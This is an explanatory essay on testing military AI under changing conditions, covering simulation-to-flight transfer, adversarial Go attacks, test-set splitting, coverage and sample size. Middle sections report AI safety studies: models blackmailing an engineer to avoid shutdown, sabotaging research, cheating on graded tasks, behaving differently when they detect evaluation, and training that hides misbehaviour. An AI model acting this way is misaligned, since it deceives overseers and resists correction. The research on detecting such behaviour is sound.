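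In December 2022, AI agents flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot on board. Their opponents and weapons were simulated. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the team had no major problems but saw "some differences compared to simulation-based results". In 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during these fights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

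The transfer worked, but the team kept changing the software. It altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 flights, and The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* says the team reprogrammed the agents almost daily. The later flights therefore show what agents can do after repeated correction, but provide little evidence of how the original versions would have performed without those changes.

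Engineers have since begun to remove the perfect information. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes tests in which an agent on the X-62A intercepted a T-38 jet using a real infrared sensor instead of simulated target data. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, though this count is not a success rate. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that autonomy tests had also begun on other F-16s by July 2026. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, mock dogfights within visual range are now routine for AI, and combat beyond visual range is the next step.

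### Self-play and the Go programs

An agent can also overfit to its opponents. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve along with it. This method produced Go programs far stronger than any human, but a program that plays only itself has little practice against styles it would never play.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The trained program won with strange play that a competent human could easily counter. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

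Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: versions of KataGo trained on positions from the attack, many rounds of training an attacker and a defender against each other, and a Go program built on a different type of network. Training on attack positions worked well against known attacks, and some defended programs were harder to beat when they had more time to search ahead. But newly trained opponents beat all of them, mostly by exploiting variations on the original weakness, and used much less computing than the defenders had. Because the new type of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause.

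The dogfighting teams used a wider mix of opponents. Heron trained Falco against 102 different agents, and Pope and colleagues used 30 in addition to self-play. The contest was not a hard test of this variety, because the human pilot had only five fights, lasting about ten minutes in all, to find a weakness, while KataGo's attackers could play as many games as their resources allowed. In the last fight, the pilot led Falco down towards the minimum altitude. Heron's earlier agents had broken that limit in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had corrected the fault and Falco did not repeat it.

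### When an opponent chooses the shift

An opponent chooses a change because the model fails on it, whereas snow falls whether or not a detector can handle it. When a model faces an opponent, the operational source Q therefore depends on the model itself, and how often a condition occurred in the past no longer predicts how often the model will meet it.

Let q_i be the share of past approaches that used tactic i, and e_i the detector's miss rate against that tactic. If people keep behaving as before, the overall miss rate is

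Σ q_i · e_i

Against an opponent who knows the detector's weaknesses and can use any of the tactics, it is

max e_i

Suppose a detector misses 2% of people who walk and 95% of people who approach in some unusual way, and only one approach in 1,000 has been unusual. A test set that matches past operations exactly will show a miss rate of about 2.1%, and more data from those operations would only confirm that figure. Once an opponent discovers the unusual approach and switches to it, the miss rate rises to 95%.

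Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells an anecdote from *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI. US Marines spent six days walking around in front of a DARPA system so that it could learn to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it unseen, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The anecdote is one DARPA official's recollection of a single game, and Scharre cautions that it did not represent what AI could do by 2023.

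The maximum covers only tactics that an opponent can discover and would find practical to use. Few soldiers would somersault 300 metres with full equipment, and finding a weakness usually takes repeated attempts against the system or a copy of it. To estimate the risk, testers therefore have to search for practical tactics that work, as KataGo's attackers did, because such tactics rarely appear in samples of past behaviour.

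### Can enough randomisation close the gap?

Many engineers respond to these problems with domain randomisation, varying the simulator's settings so widely during training that the real world should look like one more variation. This often helps. When the Salsa study mixed nine kinds of rough ground at random, individual networks averaged 86.5% on MSTAR. That matched the best single surface, without anyone having to know which one it was. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), drones flying through narrow, steeply tilted gaps succeeded much less often if training had not included random pushes and variation in how the drone responded to commands.

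However, randomisation varies only what the simulator contains. The networks that scored 77.9% without ground reflections had trained with random changes to image resolution, clutter, sensor noise and vehicle position, but none of these made up for the missing reflections. Camus and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared Salsa with MOCEM, an older simulator that searches for standard types of reflection. With the same 3D models and the same heavy randomisation, networks trained on MOCEM's images scored 80.6% on real images and those trained on Salsa's scored 86.4%. Combining the two gave 87.9%, so different simulators can partly compensate for each other's errors.

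Training on a wide range of scenarios does not guarantee good results, even when the simulator can represent the new conditions. In *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025) tested a traffic-light controller trained this way so that it could adapt quickly to new scenarios. It did reasonably well under some conditions but had errors of up to 22% under others.

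Random variation is also a poor way to find an opponent's best tactic. If a tactic needs ten particular choices in a row, and random play has a one-in-five chance of making each, it will appear about once in 9.8 million attempts. Training against an opponent that actively searches for weaknesses is much more efficient, but in the Go experiments a new attacker still won after nine rounds of such training.

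Only real data can show whether a simulator is realistic enough. Camus and colleagues suggest that scarce real measurements are more useful for adjusting the simulator or validating the model than for training. However, using the same measurements for both adjustment and validation can lead to adaptive overfitting.

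## Whether broadly trained models escape the problem

Randomising a simulator widens a model's training data only to the conditions the simulator can produce. Developers of general-purpose models get much broader data through pretraining, which means training a model on a huge general collection, such as text and pictures from the web, before adapting it to a particular task. A simple argument is that these models should not fail in new conditions the way other models do, because those failures come from narrow data.

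The argument covers only part of the operational gap. Broader training data would not fix a leaky test set, make rare targets more common or correct the record of a building that has become a school. The argument applies best to covariate shift, such as when snow first appeared in Maven's imagery, and to shortcuts that work at only one site. Even in those cases, broader data help only if they include conditions close to those in deployment. Shaya's networks did no better when trained on three radar angles instead of one if the extra angles were no closer to the test angle.

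### A straight line between two scores

Broad training might help simply by making models better, if models that do well on familiar data also do well on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this link with more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They scored the models on held-out data from the training source and on data from a different source. For many kinds of shift, the two scores lay almost exactly on a line:

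Φ⁻¹(A_Q) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(A_P) + b

Here A_P is a model's accuracy on the development source, A_Q is its accuracy on the shifted source, and Φ⁻¹ is the same conversion into standard deviations that the backtest formula uses. The constants a and b depend on the shift but are the same for every model on the line.

Two of the CIFAR-10 networks that Recht and colleagues retested show the pattern. The weaker network's accuracy fell 8.1 percentage points on the new test set and the stronger one's fell only 2.9, but both fell by about 0.45 on the converted scale.

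The table shows how well a line fitted the scores under several shifts. R² is the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for, and an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New test set built in the same way | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | New test set built in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
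| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Training for longer, changing a model's settings or adding data from the same source moved models along the line but not off it. Developers can therefore use these ordinary methods to improve performance in new conditions, but models will still do worse there than in the original conditions, by about the amount the line predicts.

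Under some shifts, accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested tumour-detection models on tissue slides from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new ones. For CIFAR-10 pictures with plain random noise added, the R² between accuracy on the original and noisy pictures was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.

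They offer a simplified model of why lines appear. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and moves their centres in a random direction. For simple linear classifiers, the slope of the line is then α/γ. The random movement hardly matters when each input has many dimensions, because a random direction is then almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one the classifier uses. This reasoning fails if someone who knows the model chooses the direction, so a line that holds across changes of weather or season is no evidence that it will hold for an opponent's camouflage.

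The line is also less useful for prediction than its fit suggests. To fit it, a tester has to score several models on labelled operational data, which already measures those models' operational performance directly. The tester also can't infer the slope for infrared video from a line fitted to satellite images.

### Effective robustness

A model that beats the line is more accurate on the shifted data than the line predicts from its score on familiar data. The difference is its effective robustness. On the new CIFAR-10 test set, a line through the two networks above predicts 90.4% for a model that scores 96% on the original. If that model scored 93% on the new set, its effective robustness would be 2.6 percentage points.

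Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. But after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the particular task), the pretrained models for CIFAR-10 and satellite images showed the same linear relationship between the two accuracies as models trained from scratch. They therefore had no effective robustness, meaning they were no more accurate on shifted data than their accuracy on familiar data would predict. On wildlife photographs, the pretrained models followed a different line. One conjecture is that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps when a wildlife camera is mounted at a new angle but not with satellites, which all look down. If this is right, pretraining on ordinary photographs may give models for overhead surveillance little extra protection against shifts in the data.

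Models used without fine-tuning behaved differently. ImageNet models applied directly to CIFAR-10 pictures fell off the line and had more nearly equal scores on the old and new test sets. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text and can classify new pictures from written descriptions of the classes, was slightly above the line. Miller and colleagues also cite a parallel study which found that pretrained models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness as they were fine-tuned. A team that fine-tunes a broad model on its own images may therefore lose some of the robustness it wanted.

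These models are small by current standards, and the results predate the general-purpose models now in use. The results still show that a high score on shifted data can have two explanations. The model may score higher on familiar data too, in line with the earlier trend, or it may be less sensitive to the shift. Only in the second case does it score higher on shifted data than other models with the same score on familiar data.

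### Unfamiliar puzzles

Recent results make a stronger case for broad training. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small interactive puzzles with no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles and the leading AI models scored under 1%, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3*. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

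General-purpose models can thus handle tasks their developers did not show them. A conclusion in March that they could not was out of date by the end of the year. The 30-point difference between the two setups also shows that performance depends heavily on the software around a model, so a score for the model alone is a poor guide to how well a product built on it will work.

Target recognition is difficult in a different way from puzzles, where a player can try a move, see what happens and revise its theory. A detector may receive a few dozen blurred pixels of a vehicle under snow, and it usually receives no feedback on whether its last answer was right. Skill at working out rules cannot restore details the sensor did not record, although it could help a system that can request another image or check a map.

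### What broad data leave out

Developers train general-purpose models mostly on data they can collect in bulk, and militaries keep much of their data secret. The developers of the leading models do not publish their full training data, so outsiders cannot measure how much of it is military, but there are indirect signs that military data is scarce. In 2023 the Pentagon had to start its own large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and the radar foundation model that Shaya tested was trained on only about 180,000 images.

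The shortage is probably worse for sensor data than for text. Manuals, histories and arms catalogues are plentiful on the web, so a language model may correctly state a missile's range and the usual organisation of a tank battalion. Its training data is much less likely to include recent infrared video of such a battalion under camouflage nets. A buyer should ask how broad the training data is for each kind of input.

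### Fine-tuning on narrow data

Developers usually fill such gaps by fine-tuning a broad model on a small, specialised dataset. This reintroduces narrow data, which can change the model's behaviour well beyond the intended task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, including a suggestion that a bored user try expired medicines.

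The side effects do not always spread so far. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst of its automatically graded tasks, many of which rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model cheated on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere, unless a prompt told it that it would be graded. A safety test that never mentioned grading would therefore have missed the problem.

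The effect of fine-tuning also depends on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different explanatory documents, then gave them identical fine-tuning. In an example from The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, two models learned the same preferences about cheese. One had been trained on documents that explained the preferences by pro-American values, and it moved towards pro-American positions on policy. The other, whose documents explained them by affordability, came to favour accessible products in art and fashion. A buyer who inspects only the fine-tuning data therefore cannot predict how the finished model will behave.

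### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic found a clear case of narrow improvement in its own safety training. One of its tests places a model in a fictional company and gives it an opportunity to do harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 took such opportunities 22% of the time on average, across scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

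The first remedy, training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. Using responses that also explained the assistant's ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of training text reduced it to about 1%.

Training on cases like those in a test for blackmail improved behaviour on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Anthropic had used such cases to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes the remaining problem harder to detect.

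This is overfitting in the broad sense. The training scenarios resembled the test scenarios without copying them, and more text from the same source kept improving the test score. A military contractor could produce the same result by learning what kind of scene the acceptance test contains and collecting thousands of similar scenes to train on.

Training on conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better. The assistant has no opportunity to do harm in these conversations, yet three million tokens of them matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

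The advice conversations succeeded because of the quality of their answers as well as their breadth. The developers had Claude rewrite each answer to follow the constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19% instead of about 1%, even though both versions of the conversations were equally unlike the test.

Other evidence from Anthropic is mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods by repeatedly checking them against safety benchmarks, and the best methods for ten kinds of failure also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with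 longer conversations and on larger models.

These findings are compatible, since Lindsey describes what often happens while the other two studies report their most successful methods. None of them shows a buyer how to tell from the test score alone whether an improvement will carry over. Kutasov and colleagues could tell only because they had kept separate audits that looked different from the training cases.

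### When the training data are unknown

Testers can ask for a specialised model's development data, but they often do not know the source P of a general-purpose model's training data, so they cannot define which inputs are unlike that data. An image of a tank in snow may be new to the model, or the training data may have contained thousands like it. Miller and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem with pretrained models and continued to treat only the task-specific training data as familiar.

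If nobody can sample from P, a tester can still measure the error rate in operation, but cannot tell how much of the operational gap comes from a test that overstated performance and how much comes from changed conditions. A public test score is a poor baseline because contamination may have inflated it.

Language models can also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it misjudged how often they would misbehave. OpenAI adds that an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models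 may be obviously artificial to the next, so testers have to keep rebuilding such tests.

Few public tests cover military work. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counts 54 benchmarking studies of language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025, and finds that only about 2% concern defence. Most of those deal with cyberattacks and biosecurity. The count comes from a simple search of a preprint repository, so it misses classified tests and probably misclassifies some studies, but neither problem is likely to change the conclusion that public benchmarks neglect military planning. CSIS uses the count to argue for its own defence benchmarking project. Its proposals include studies that compare the same task with and without AI assistance, which would measure whether a model helps its users even if its training data is unknown.

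### Fast plans in Air Force exercises

The US Air Force ran a comparison like this during its 2025 DASH exercises. In the second exercise, six industry teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes.

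Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He did not say how many plans had such faults, so the speed advantage is hard to interpret. An officer who spent more than about 95 seconds checking each of the ten plans would take longer than the human team needed to write three. Breaking Defense notes that subtle errors like this take more expertise to catch than blatant ones. The Air Force said that in the first exercise, AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than humans made.

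The public accounts do not specify what kind of AI the teams used. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* uses the word "hallucinations", which is usually associated with language models, but the Air Force described the tools only as "microservices", small programs that each do one job. The tools could have been language models, conventional planning software or a mixture.

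There is also no evidence that the errors were overfitting in either sense. The general blamed the short schedule, which left no time to include every relevant factor. If a tool had no weather data, or no rule connecting cloud with infrared sensors, its developers need to add it. If the tool had weather data but had learned only from examples in clear skies, they need to add examples with cloud. Running the same target list with clear and cloudy forecasts would show whether the tool's choice of weapon responds to the weather. If it doesn't, the developers would still have to inspect the tool's inputs and training data to find out why.

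## Building a test set that represents operations

Testers often cannot see a general-purpose model's training data, but they can choose the test data. The right choice depends on what the buyer wants to know. A score of 95% for vehicle detection is little use to a buyer who does not know which vehicles, sensors, places and users the test covered.

### The claim under test

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators too often start from the data they happen to have instead of the decision the test has to support. It is a position paper without new data, and its main example is driving. Companies that test self-driving cars in California have had to report disengagements, when a person takes over from the automated system. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads may report fewer of them than a company with a better car that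 tests in a city centre. Crash counts also mean little without the mileage, because a fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash.

Engineers working on automated driving call the places, roads, weather and traffic that a system should be able to handle its operational design domain. Lin and colleagues treat this domain as part of a performance claim, not as a qualification to add afterwards. The equivalent for a military recogniser is its operating conditions, the stated range of places, sensors, weather, targets and users for which someone claims a level of performance.

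A testable claim might read as follows. In daylight video from one named type of drone, flying between 500 and 2,000 metres over temperate farmland and forest in any season, the detector finds at least 90% of armoured vehicles that are at least half visible. It raises no more than one false alarm per ten square kilometres, and operators with standard training review its alerts. From this wording, the tester knows what to collect and the buyer knows that night, desert and other drones are outside the claim. The claim still needs a rule on whether a burnt-out tank counts as a vehicle.

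### Covering combinations of conditions

The tester next lists the factors that vary within the claim, such as season, terrain, altitude, time of day and type of vehicle. As *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) sets out, the number of combinations is the product of the number of values each factor can take, so it grows very quickly with each added factor. Eight factors with four values each give 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations, which is more than any programme will collect images of.

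Software engineers handle the same difficulty with combinatorial testing, which requires every pair (or every triple) of values to appear in at least one test. Eight factors with four values each form 28 pairs of factors, and each of those has 16 pairs of values, for a total of 448. One collection trip under fixed conditions covers 28 of these value pairs, so covering them all takes at least 16 trips, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) reports that the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

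Researchers at Virginia Tech and NIST, the US standards agency, adapted the idea to training and test data. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) defines a way to compare two datasets by the combinations of feature values each contains. Coverage is the share of possible pairs of values that appear in a dataset. The paper's example has four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) and three features with two values each (hair or no hair, live birth or eggs, and ocean or woods). Twelve pairs are possible and ten appear, so coverage is 83%. The missing pairs are a hairy animal that lays eggs and an egg-laying animal in the ocean.

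For a planned deployment, the more useful figure is the share of pairs in the operational data T that are missing from the development data S:

|pairs in T but not in S| / |pairs in T|

Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, applied this to an aircraft detector trained on about 22,000 images from Southern California. They described each image by twelve colour and brightness statistics, divided each statistic into three ranges, and paired each range with the label "plane" or "no plane". The southern images lacked 8 of the 67 pairs (12%) found in images from Northern California, while the northern images lacked only 1 of the 60 pairs found in the southern ones. The southern model was 93% accurate in the north, below the 98% its users wanted. Lanus and Freeman report no drop in accuracy for a northern model used in the south.

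Cody and colleagues then added 157 northern images to the training data, choosing images with combinations of five values that were missing from it. Accuracy on the remaining northern images rose to 97%, compared with 95% when they added 157 random northern images. The comparison favors the first method, because choosing unusual images for training also removes them from the test. If the model trained with random additions had misclassified all 157 of the chosen images, leaving them out of its test would have raised its score by about 1.6 points, most of the 2-point difference.

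Coverage is useful only if the list of factors includes the ones that affect performance. To find them, Virginia Tech researchers leave one combination of factor values out of the training data, train a new model, and compare its performance on test images with and without that combination. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) used this method for aircraft detection in satellite images in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. Image resolution, the type of natural landscape and the hour of day affected both the share of aircraft found and the share of detections that were correct. Season affected only the share of aircraft found, and the evidence for that was weak (p = 0.04 in one of ten comparisons). The satellite's viewing angle affected neither measure, but viewing angle made a large difference in Shaya's radar experiments, so a list of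 factors that works for one sensor may be wrong for another.

The basic measure also records only whether a pair is present, so one snowy image of a tank counts as much as a thousand. A tester should set a minimum number of cases for each pair. Covering all pairs can still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as snow, dusk and a steep viewing angle. Coverage predicts errors better on some datasets than on others, according to *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (Cody and Freeman, 2023).

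A tester with logs of past operations can estimate how often future operations will involve combinations of conditions that are missing from the logs. *Blind-Spot Mass* builds on the Good–Turing method, which in its simplest form divides the number of combinations seen exactly once by the total number of cases. If 60 combinations occur exactly once in a log of 1,000 flights, about 6% of future flights will involve a combination that is not in the log. The estimate assumes that future flights come from the same distribution as past ones.

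### Collecting and weighting the cases

A test set needs enough cases from each important condition to measure performance there, even if the condition is rare. The tester can then estimate the overall error rate in operation by averaging the error rates measured in each condition, weighted by that condition's expected share of operational inputs.

Suppose a detector has these results:

| Condition | Expected share of vehicles | Miss rate |
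|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 5% |
| Haze or broken cloud | 28% | 12% |
| Snow | 2% | 60% |

The weighted miss rate is 8.1%, even though the detector is nearly useless in snow. If the tester collects 1,000 independent images in the expected proportions, only 20 show snow, and the 95% margin of error on the snow miss rate is about 21 points either way. If the tester instead takes a third of the images from each condition, that margin shrinks to about 5 points, while the margin on the overall miss rate widens only from 1.6 to 1.9 points. If the claim concerns the share of alerts that are correct, the weights must also reflect how common targets are among all objects.

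Some conditions need their own line in the report because errors there have serious consequences. A detector that mistakes one truck in 100 for a tank may be acceptable, but the same error rate for marked ambulances may not be. Ambulances are too rare to change the average error rate, so testers have to collect examples deliberately and publish that result separately.

A model's accuracy on its worst group of data can be far below its average. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the data change in realistic ways between training and use. On one of them, a model that detects abusive online comments was 92.2% accurate on average but only 56.0% accurate on its worst group. Each group consisted of comments that mentioned the same demographic identity and were either all abusive or all non-abusive.

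Some test cases will not come from the field. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) recommends documenting how closely each test resembles operations. If the only snowy images come from a simulator, testers should label the snow result as simulated.

### Splitting by whole groups

A group split puts all examples from one site, flight, date or sensor in either the training set or the test set. Splitting by site measures errors at places absent from the training data, as in deployment. A random split puts images of the same places in both sets, so near-duplicates and local shortcuts lower the test error.

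*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) recommends holding out whichever group will be new at deployment. A hospital that will use a model on new patients needs a split by patient, while a company that will sell it to new hospitals needs a split by hospital. Repeating a random split many times does not help, because even if the scores agree closely, they all estimate performance on patients who also appear in the training data.

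In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of test split matters in an experiment in two German mines. They trained networks to recognise stretches of tunnel from small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field, recorded by smartphones. In the first mine, they trained 112 network configurations under each of three splits. The median precision, averaged over locations, was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 on a phone absent from training, and 0.532 on a new person carrying a new phone. The random split put near-copies in both the training and test sets, because the networks read the signal in overlapping windows. In some configurations, neighbouring windows shared 99.86% of their readings.

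The random split was also a poor way to choose a model. When the 16 configurations that failed under every split are excluded, the random-split ranking had almost no correlation with the rankings for a new phone (−0.05) or a new person (−0.11), while those two rankings agreed closely with each other (0.82). For example, adding the phone's tilt to the input usually raised the random-split score but lowered performance on new phones and people.

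Platte and colleagues returned to the first mine 34 months later with a newer phone and the person whose data they had held out. They tested the old networks without retraining. For the best type of input, median precision was 0.422 at the locations they could still reach, compared with 0.656 for a new person in the original test. Part of the drop came from the markers, which they had to reposition using plans and landmarks. The score from the split by person was still too optimistic, but it was a much better guide to later performance than a score near 0.99.

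*WILDS* contains similar comparisons for images. The table shows four of its 2020 results. The wildlife score is F1, averaged over species. F1 combines the share of animals found with the share of identifications that are right. The other scores are accuracies.

| Task | What is new | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
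| Naming animals in wildlife photographs | Camera location | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads from above | Country | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellites, worst region | Years | 48.6% | 32.3% |

New data may be harder for reasons unrelated to the shift. For instance, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder for any model to count. For the wheat and satellite tasks, Koh and colleagues therefore obtained the "familiar" score by adding some data from the new conditions to the training set and testing on the new conditions. The difference between the columns in those two rows reflects the effect of not having trained on the new conditions. For the other two tasks, they compared scores on different test images, so some of the gap could come from a difference in difficulty.

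These results do not show how large a typical drop is, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops. They also list datasets where performance hardly changed, including object recognition for driving in different locations. Grouping can also make little difference to the score. In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026), keeping each scene on one side of the split lowered the average AUC over 30 runs only from 0.913 to 0.903. But all the scenes came from one dataset, so even the lower figure is weak evidence of performance in a new city.

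Developers also need to split their validation data by group. Otherwise they will choose the model that does best on familiar sites. *WILDS* uses separate sets of wildlife cameras for training, validation and testing, so developers choose a model by its results in new places and testers then measure it in other new places.

### How many independent cases

If a model's true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence, the tester sets this equal to 0.05. For 300 trials:

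(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model has no failures in n trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, or about 1% for 300 trials. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Showing that the detector of rare targets meets the false-alarm rate it needed, one in 1,100, would take about 3,300 non-targets with no false alarms. The bound applies only to the conditions the trials came from, so 300 successes in summer put no limit on the failure rate in winter.

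Images from one video are not independent trials. If a detector misses a tank in one frame, it will probably miss the same tank in the next. Let ρ be the correlation between the results on two images from the same video, and m the number of images per video. The design effect measures how much this correlation inflates the variance of the score:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a test set has 1,813 image crops from 80 videos, about 22.7 per video, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 21.7 × 0.5, or about 11.8. The test set therefore carries about as much information as 153 independent cases (1,813 ÷ 11.8). If the model scores 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.8 points either way. Treating all 1,813 crops as independent would give a margin of only 1.4 points.

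More frames from the same videos would hardly help. As m grows, the number of effectively independent cases approaches a limit of 160, which is the number of videos divided by ρ. Taking the same 1,813 crops from 160 videos would raise the number of effectively independent cases from 153 to about 294. Money for more data is usually better spent on new flights and new sites.

The value of ρ here is an assumption, and a real test should estimate it from how much the error rate varies between videos. The same crops would be equivalent to about 573 independent cases if ρ were 0.1, and to 80 if it were 1. Baygin and colleagues recommend the cautious count, treating 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people as 30 cases for any claim about new people. That count is exact only if ρ is 1. The unit counted also has to match the claim. The tumour result for new conditions in *WILDS* comes from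 thousands of images but only one held-out hospital, so it provides little evidence of how much accuracy varies between hospitals.

### Keeping the test set unseen

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a research centre that works for the US defence department, wrote advice for defence evaluators after observing that many did not follow standard practice. It recommends making test sets large and varied enough to represent future data, and keeping test data strictly separate from the data used for design. It also recommends measuring how performance changes when testers alter the inputs slightly, for example by adding blur or noise, and when the data come from a different source, such as a new sensor or threat.

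Once a developer has received the test data, even just to run the evaluation and report the result, the data are no longer unseen and evaluators should not reuse them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory prefers a completely new test set for each test or programme milestone. Alternatively, the evaluator can send the inputs without labels and score the developer's answers, or require the developer to hand over the model, then run it without sharing any data.

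Only the last of these keeps the images secret. A developer who receives unlabelled images can still label them by hand or collect similar ones for training. Even when the evaluator runs the model, repeated use of the same test data can inflate the score. The laboratory therefore advises varying the data between rounds. It also suggests asking developers to predict their score in advance. A score far below the prediction may mean they have overfitted their own data, or that the evaluator's data come from a different source.

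The 2021 advice calls for "sufficient" variety but doesn't say how to measure it. Combinatorial coverage is one way to do so. Seif and colleagues add that testing should continue until a system retires and that evaluators should combine evidence from every stage. One co-author is from the Pentagon's operational-test office, but the paper is not official guidance. Contractors often keep their development data private, so Seif and colleagues propose that they share summaries instead. In their example, a map of a drone detector's errors shows that most occur near the edges of the picture. An evaluator who knew this could collect more images with vehicles near the edges without seeing the contractor's images.

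### Testing for a war that has not happened

Testers cannot sample a future war, so any weights they give to its terrain, weather and tactics are partly guesses. That is a good reason not to quote one overall error rate as a forecast, but results for separate conditions are still useful. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends measuring them even when nobody knows how likely each condition is. A commander who learns that a detector misses 60% of vehicles in snow can act on that without knowing how often it will snow.

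Separate results also limit the overall error rate for any mix of the tested conditions, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest component. If developers reduced the miss rate in snow to 15% and no other condition was worse, no combination of clear, hazy and snowy days could push the overall rate above 15%. Let u be the share of operational inputs outside the tested conditions. Even if the model fails on every one of those,

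R_Q ≤ (1 − u) · max e_c + u
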